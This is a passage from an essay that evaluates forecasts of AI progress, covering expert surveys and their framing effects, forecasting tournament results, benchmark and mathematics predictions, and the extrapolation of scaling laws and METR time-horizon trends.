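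Each survey included two versions of the question about human-level AI. Some respondents predicted the date of high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Others predicted when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, described in the surveys as full automation of labour. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of each.

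| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and four co-authors (2017) reported the 2016 figures as 45 and 120 years away. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 date for tasks as 2059, but small corrections to the analysis moved it to 2060. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a fourth round, held in December 2024. AI Impacts published the full results in September 2026.

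Researchers who answer such a survey may differ from those who ignore the invitation. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could compare, but people with strong views about the future of AI may still have been more likely to take part.

The predicted date for automating all tasks moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then another 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, and forecasters should change their minds when something surprises them. The changes in the predicted date for automating all occupations are harder to explain. That date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. It is hard to think of anything researchers could have learned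 by 2022 that would delay the automation of all occupations by 28 years without also delaying the automation of all tasks. Some of the movement may be noise, because a few respondents gave extremely large numbers of years.

The earlier survey rounds suggest that researchers were not continuing the old habit of predicting AI in 15 to 25 years. Sarma and colleagues wonder whether they were, pointing out that the 2023 date of 2047 was still about two decades away. But in 2016 that habit would have produced a date between 2031 and 2041, and respondents gave 2061. Six years later they gave almost the same year, so the event had come closer, as it should if people have a fixed date in mind.

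### Different wordings, different dates

In 2023, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use either date. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, or nearly so. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

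Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first predicted the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. Even Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they summarize the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

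Wording also affected the forecasts when the event stayed the same. A random half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For machines that could do every task, the combined 50% date was 17 years away among people asked for years and 34 years away among people asked for probabilities. The same pattern had appeared in both earlier surveys.

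*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the unprocessed answers, which make the conflict easier to see. The median respondent in one half of the sample thought there was a 50% chance of such machines within 20 years. In the other half, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

Because the halves were random and large, they must have held much the same views on average, so the difference came from the question. People who have learned to forecast something should have an estimate before they hear how the question is worded. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain should also give a 70% chance of a dry day. Many of the AI researchers seem instead to have formed an answer on the spot, using the numbers in the question as a guide.

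The framing effects are evidence that the researchers had no settled views about dates, which are what the headlines report, but they don't show that the researchers knew nothing. Many people who understand a subject are bad at expressing what they know as probabilities. A researcher might reliably judge which of two tasks will be automated first without having a stable view about the year of either.

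The respondents also disagreed with each other, and many seem not to have realised how much. The middle 70% of respondents put the chance that within 20 years machines would be able to do every task at between 4% and 75%. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing, only 10% answered "a lot". Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected the milestone 11 years earlier than everyone else, though AI researchers around the world read much the same research.

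Answers about catastrophe varied less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% on three and 10% on the other. AI Impacts considers the finding robust. But 10% is twice 5%, just as 34 years is twice 17, so the answers are less steady than they appear. Even identical answers would show only that researchers were consistent, since they might all have chosen 5% as a convenient way to say "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

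### How analysts arrive at a headline date

To get the 2047 date, which no respondent was asked about, Grace and colleagues had to turn each person's three answers into a curve showing the probability for every year, and then combine the curves. Adamczewski repeated the analysis of the 2023 survey with different choices at each step.

When Adamczewski combined everyone's answers, the choice of curve made little difference, although it sometimes badly misrepresented individual respondents. The original analysis used gamma distributions, a family of curves that can pass exactly through two points but generally not three. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%.

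The method of combining them matters much more. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event happening by some year at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%, and neither is obviously the right summary. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities. Averaging the years would not have worked, because a handful of people gave very large numbers. The mean answer for how long it would take until all occupations had a 50% chance of being automatable was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

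Adamczewski prefers to use the median and to pool the answers about tasks and occupations, on the grounds that they concern the same event. The table shows the effect. Using the original method, Adamczewski calculates 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
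| Occupations only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. There may be no correct choice, because the two questions got such different answers.

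People who cite the survey tend to choose the earliest date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited it, seven of which reported a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the result for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the result for occupations.

Published graphs can also make researchers look more united than they are. The original graph has a band around the combined forecast that shows how precisely the survey measured the *average* opinion. The band is narrow because the survey had thousands of respondents. To show disagreement, Adamczewski plotted the middle half of individual forecasts, which ran from 1% to 60% for the chance of automation by 2048. A band containing 95% of the forecasts would have covered almost the whole graph. Some of this range comes from the wording of the questions, so Adamczewski notes that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined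 or unstable" rather than divided.

### Milestones closer to the present

The surveys also asked about narrower achievements. In 2016, researchers predicted that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. They did not expect it to write a bestselling book until 2049 or to work as a surgeon until 2053.

These dates mark a 50% chance, so if the forecasts are well calibrated, about half the milestones should arrive early and half late. A fair test therefore needs many milestones and someone to judge when each one arrived. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, so a task could count as feasible even if no laboratory ever tried it. Grace and colleagues also kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI could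 already do it, so some respondents may have given future dates for tasks that others considered done.

The dates for these narrower tasks were steadier. Thirty-two of the tasks appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and their 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for all tasks and 48 for all occupations. Dates a few years away have less room to move, which must explain part of the difference. Researchers may also find it easier to form a stable opinion about a specific task, such as folding laundry, than about all human work.

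Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They gave AI a 50% chance of doing this by about 2050, 27 years away. In the December 2024 round, the median date was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, less than two years after that round, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

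The respondents were far off on a question close to their own field, about the kind of achievement Armstrong and Sotala had used to illustrate how hard insight is to predict. But this is only one question, and it is memorable because the miss was so large. The median alone also doesn't show how badly the respondents did, because that depends on how likely they thought an early solution was. Someone with a median of 2054 might have given a 10% chance to a solution by the end of 2026, in which case they were unlucky, or a 0.1% chance, in which case they were badly overconfident.

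## How forecasts of near-term AI progress have scored

Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys mostly gave dates years or decades away, and any reward they received did not depend on accuracy. Organisers of forecasting tournaments instead ask for probabilities on questions that will soon resolve under published rules, and reward the people who score well. Enough tournament questions about AI have now resolved to compare experts with superforecasters, the public and simple forecasting rules.

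### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They gave initial and final forecasts and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed.

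By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Three concerned AI benchmarks: MATH, made up of problems from mathematics competitions; MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to these outcomes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

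| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark, the percentage is presumably the probability that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one AI reached. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would then average about 50% over many benchmarks, because scores would beat expectations as often as they fell short. Optimists give higher percentages whatever the score turns out to be, so a higher percentage is better here only because both groups were well below 50%. The four results also aren't independent, since they all depended on language models improving quickly.

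Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

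Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of a class of 100 and third from the bottom.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. AI scores changed quickly, so the "no change" rule must have done badly on them. The overall result therefore doesn't show that AI experts were worse than that rule at forecasting AI.

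Pooling helped a great deal. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but not that it beat trend extrapolation. Suppose, for example, that two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 60%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, but their average forecast of 40% scores a better 0.36. The Brier score squares errors and so penalises large ones heavily, so a compromise scores better than the two people do on average. Pooling cannot correct a mistake that everybody shares, because if both people had said 10%, their average would also have been 10%.

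Some of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from hearing news earlier. During the tournament, a model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% by 2024, but raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. One participant commented on Steinhardt's article that they had declined to answer the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

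### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its monthly panel, which started in June 2025, to run for at least three years because a one-time tournament can't show whether people improve with feedback. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The organisers publish detailed resolution rules, pay more for accurate forecasts, and plan to show panelists how their past accuracy compares with other people's. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

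The table compares some forecasts with what happened. Most of the outcome figures come from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025. FrontierMath contains problems like those a mathematics doctoral student might spend several days on, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) contains difficult programming problems. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
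|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

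Every forecast in the table was too low or looks likely to be, but the programming result is less precise than it seems. The panelists answered between November 20 and December 20, 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a new OpenAI model scored 33% after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. The earlier leading models had solved one each, and the new model solved five. A score of 53% would mean solving eight. The panelists were still much too cautious, but each additional problem solved raises the score by nearly 7 percentage points.

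The time horizon forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

The experts' forecasts also imply a sudden slowdown. The horizon would have to double more than once in about eight months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. But the median expert gave it only a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, so the next one and a quarter doublings would take more than three years. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028. The experts would have needed a reason to expect progress to slow just after the end of the year.

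Knowledge of computer science seems to have made little difference to the forecasts. In the panel's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers, and the few differences were rarely statistically significant. This may be partly because the organisers show everybody the same past figures before they answer. Experts as a whole expected faster progress than the public, whose median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 50%.

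### Which groups came closest

Todd used the panel's forecasts and other predictions to compare groups over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have done pretty well by expecting things in six to 18 months when these leaders predicted them in six.

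Todd's questions weren't a random sample, since most were ones Todd had also forecast, and they cover a single period in which AI advanced unusually fast. In such a period, ranking forecasters by accuracy is almost the same as ranking them by optimism. The company leaders' place in the ranking is less certain than the others' because they make most of their predictions in interviews and essays, not in answers to the panel's questions. Several have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of those dates haven't passed.

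In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing a very rapid route to superhuman AI. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting the figure at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario shows the course of events its writers thought was the single most likely, but their median dates were later.

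AI progress can look on schedule or about a third too slow on the same measurements, depending on which version of a forecast is the baseline. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the 80% time horizon is growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

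One group made much better benchmark forecasts. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the year ahead, recruiting them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

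| Benchmark | Best score at time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters guessed too high on some questions and too low on others, so their accuracy didn't come merely from predicting huge increases for everything. But OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%. Forecasters who knew about o3 had much less progress left to predict.

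The same people were less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI thinks they had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but weren't more accurate.

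Some of Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 are about abilities that no benchmark measures. In January, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave the easier ones about an 80% chance of being possible for AI by the end of the year and the harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores these predictions as of August 13. AI could already play a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solve the hardest problem in that year's Olympiad, and could probably create a simple visual novel. Organising a child's birthday party was borderline, and making a coherent four-minute film seemed likely to be possible by December.

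AI could not clearly do any of the harder tasks, although it had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a leading journal. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding. Cotra concluded that tasks were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of the year. By August it had managed three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones, which is somewhat ahead of that schedule, but the error is much smaller than the panel's on FrontierMath.

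### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics has produced the largest surprises, and several people published probabilities well in advance. In late 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the writer on AI risk Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their views of AI progress led to different predictions, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. An AI reached gold in July 2025, so their forecasts can be scored alongside those from the 2022 tournament.

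| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 |
| Paul Christiano | 8% | (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85 |
| Tournament domain experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 16% | (0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71 |

All four scores are worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% would have scored. The forecasters may still have been well calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about once in 12 times, and those with a 2.3% chance about once in 43.

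Christiano worked out beforehand how much the result should count. If an observer trusted the two men equally, a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. This would raise Yudkowsky's share of the trust from 50% to 67%. Without a gold medal, Christiano's share would rise only to 92 / (92 + 84), or about 52%. Christiano later said it was reasonable to change one's mind much less than this, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. He had never worked in automated theorem proving, and had reached 8% after looking up old problems and the scores needed for medals.

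A commenter who had won an Olympiad silver medal and served on the jury of a harder competition broke the question into parts. The commenter reasoned that existing software could solve geometry problems once they were turned into algebra, and that in many years these would be worth 14 of the 42 points. An AI would then need to solve the easiest problem in combinatorics and one in algebra or number theory to have a chance of gold. The commenter concluded that gold was much more likely than solving the hardest problem, which Christiano had given a 4% chance. The AI systems of 2025 did win gold without solving the hardest problem. Detailed knowledge of the contest helped with one part of the forecast, but the commenter gave no overall probability to score.

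The bet did little to settle the larger disagreement. After the gold medal, one reader said they had lost track of which views of AI the two forecasts were based on.

The panel's second survey ran in August and September 2025, after the Olympiad result was known. The organisers asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced these seven problems in 2000, with a million-dollar prize for each, and mathematicians had since solved one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

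A crude extrapolation from the past gives almost the same near-term figures as the panel's forecasts. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution, with or without AI, would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. One solution is very little evidence for a rate, and the panelists didn't necessarily make their forecasts this way. But their median forecast for 2030 was no higher than someone who knew nothing about AI might have given.

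The experts' forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These forecasters also cited AI's rapid progress on the Olympiad and FrontierMath, and the fact that proofs can be checked. They thought improved language models with specialised tools would be enough.

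People with low forecasts argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many thought that a solution needed new concepts, and that language models could only recombine existing ones. Some pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made the dates of 2027 and 2030 almost impossible however good AI became.

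OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The optimists had the better argument about what AI could do. The head of DeepMind was wrong about which company would succeed, but was only a couple of months off on the date. Todd had given a Millennium solution a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because of an expected gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

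If the September proof counts, the panel's 20% for 2030 scores 0.64, and an expert who said 50% scores 0.25. If the question requires the prize itself, the proof can't count before September 2028, and a low probability for 2027 could still score well. A forecaster could therefore score well by knowing the prize rules while being wrong about AI, and it would be hard to tell from the score which kind of knowledge had been tested.

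### Whether forecasters learn

In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best benchmark scores in each of the next four years. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH by mid-2022, but the result was 50.3%. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited this result as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The tournament's forecasts were still too low, and so were the panel's three years later.

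Steinhardt did better with the forecasts he published in July 2022 for the following June, which he accompanied with his reasoning. The results were close to what he had expected, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was slightly better. Steinhardt had broken the expected progress on MATH into separate causes, such as larger models and better ways of prompting them, so he could check each one afterwards. He had identified most of the important causes but had forgotten that new models would also be trained on more data.

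Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's work as showing that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is much weaker than this suggests, because Steinhardt assessed them differently each year. His impression that they did poorly in the first year came from informal hallway conversations, but in the second year he looked at written forecasts, some of them made for a reward. The researchers may have improved, or they may have taken more care with the written forecasts.

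The panel allows a better comparison because the same people answer more than one survey. In the first survey, the organisers asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. They repeated the question in the eighth survey, nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.39 for superforecasters (from 7.50 to 7.89), 0.20 for experts (from 7.86 to 8.06) and only 0.07 for the public.

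Superforecasters therefore closed about half of the gap between their forecasts and the experts'. They have revised their forecasts well on other subjects, so this may be a sensible response to evidence. But nobody can yet say whether the new forecasts are better, because the question is about 2040. After the same nine months of news, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

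Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters give each surprise too little weight. Someone who expects to give a probability of 40% next month should give 40% today, so good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. A single upward revision may be a response to news that nobody could have foreseen, but that explanation is less likely when forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks in 2022, 2025 and 2026.

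Todd describes two mistakes of this kind. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at its recent faster pace or return to the older, slower one, and Todd often forecast something halfway between. Todd also didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since, although the later forecasts have had less time to be proven wrong.

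### Optimism or skill

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress for years, but that doesn't prove that nobody has any skill at forecasting it. A person who knew nothing about AI could have beaten the panel on several questions by doubling its forecasts, but the same method would do badly when progress slowed. For the same reason, experts don't show skill just by being more optimistic than superforecasters while AI is advancing quickly. The tournament's experts were also more optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, and it made them less accurate. These were probably different people from the AI experts, but specialists in any technology may tend to expect too much of it.

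The experts' higher probabilities on AI are still some evidence that they understood it better. They gave Olympiad gold a probability of 8.6%, which is 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. An observer who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better understanding of AI should raise the probability that the experts did to 3.7 / (3.7 + 1), or about 79%. The three benchmarks support the same conclusion, but they add less evidence than three independent results would, because the same improvement in language models produced them all. Some of the difference between the groups may also be due to Minerva.

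Forecasters would show skill more clearly if they could tell where AI would advance quickly and where it wouldn't. There are a few signs that some can. The AI Digest group overestimated progress on one benchmark and underestimated it on others, but most of its forecasts were fairly close. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. But simply predicting "no change" would also have been right about the economy, and nobody has compared the AI Digest group's benchmark forecasts with a good trend rule over several years.

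On present evidence, AI experts had a modest advantage over superforecasters in 2022, but it didn't last. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters expected both an eight-hour time horizon and AGI earlier than the experts did. Capable outsiders seem to have learned within four years what the experts had known about the speed of AI progress.

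## How far trends in AI capability can be extrapolated

Knowing how fast AI has improved helps a forecaster only if past progress is a reliable guide to future progress. Forecasters can test this by fitting a curve to old measurements and checking how well it predicts newer ones. Some measures of AI are predictable in this way, but they are often not the ones people most want to forecast.

### Training loss

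A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its training loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, count this among the most robust regularities in machine learning, and cite studies by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). In its simplest form the relation is a power law, also known as a scaling law:

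loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to data. If *α* is 0.05, using ten times as much computing power multiplies the part of the loss above *E* by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left of that part by another 11%. Engineers can therefore fit the curve to small, cheap training runs and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it.

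The price of computing power has also fallen fairly steadily for decades, largely because transistor counts have grown, which is the example Armstrong and Sotala used to illustrate grind. A forecaster can combine the two trends to estimate the loss a model will reach when trained on a given budget, but can't infer from a lower loss whether the model can repair software or prove a theorem.

### From computing power to test scores

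Benchmark scores can't follow a power law indefinitely, because they cannot rise above 100%. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve instead:

score = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *b* log *C*)))

The score starts near *y*₀, which might be 25% on a test with four options per question, and levels off at *y*₀ + *L*. The constants *a* and *b* set where the rise begins and how steep it is.

If scores on a test follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve from 0 to 100%, a model with score *s* is at position ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) along the curve. By this measure, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Steady progress means covering equal distances along the curve in equal times.

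| Rise in score | Distance along the curve |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 50% to 67% | 0.71 |
| 96% to 98% | 0.71 |

When *s* is small, 1 − *s* is close to 1, so each doubling of the score covers a distance of about ln 2, or 0.69. A model that advances by 0.8 every six months would score roughly 2%, 4%, 9%, 18%, 33%, 53% and 71%. Someone who extrapolated linearly from the first two scores would expect the fifth score to be 10% instead of 33%.

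Such curves may shift over time. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI made it an engineering goal to predict a large model's performance from smaller training runs, but several later studies found that benchmark scores are noisy and only loosely related to training loss. Zhang and colleagues looked for a more stable relation in the scores of several thousand openly available models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the curve that 98% of models fell below, as an estimate of the best score developers could get from a given amount of computing power. They then tested each curve on models from the next few months.

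On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On competition mathematics, too many newer models scored above the curve because developers had learned to get better results from the same computing power.

The test is lenient because at most 100% of models can fall below a curve, so a curve that was far too high would miss the 98% target by only 2 points. A rule that ignored computing power had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues also compared old and new models only where the two groups overlapped in computing power, so they did not test predictions for larger models.

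*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a curve to the pass rates of models trained with less computing power, then used it to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most. For the models and benchmark studied, the forecasts were useful if the curve included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. When it included only models below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years, and training methods would also change in that time, as they did in mathematics.

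### Combined indices

Because single benchmarks saturate, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The method comes from educational testing. In a typical version, the chance that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. This is the same S-shaped curve with ability in place of computing power. If some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, statisticians can put the two on a common scale and continue the index after the easy one fills up.

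Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight kinds of curve on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems. It fits each curve to the data up to some date, measures the curve's errors over the following six months, then moves the date forward and repeats.

Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. On the others, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each of these measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate.

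The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight. The analysts fitted each curve using only the data available at the time, but they designed the test knowing that reasoning models had arrived and mattered. Even a forecaster who fitted the first line perfectly in mid-2024 could not have fitted the second, because it had not yet begun.

### Twenty months from a one-hour horizon

METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After METR replaced some tasks and added longer ones, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave the same long-run doubling time of 196 days, although METR did not remeasure the oldest models. The method also does not assume this growth, since, as Fithian notes, the statistical model used to estimate the horizons does not use release dates.

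The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every task's length by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would distort the doubling time. This could happen if METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

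In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about one hour. If it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

horizon = 1 hour × 2^(*t*/*d*)

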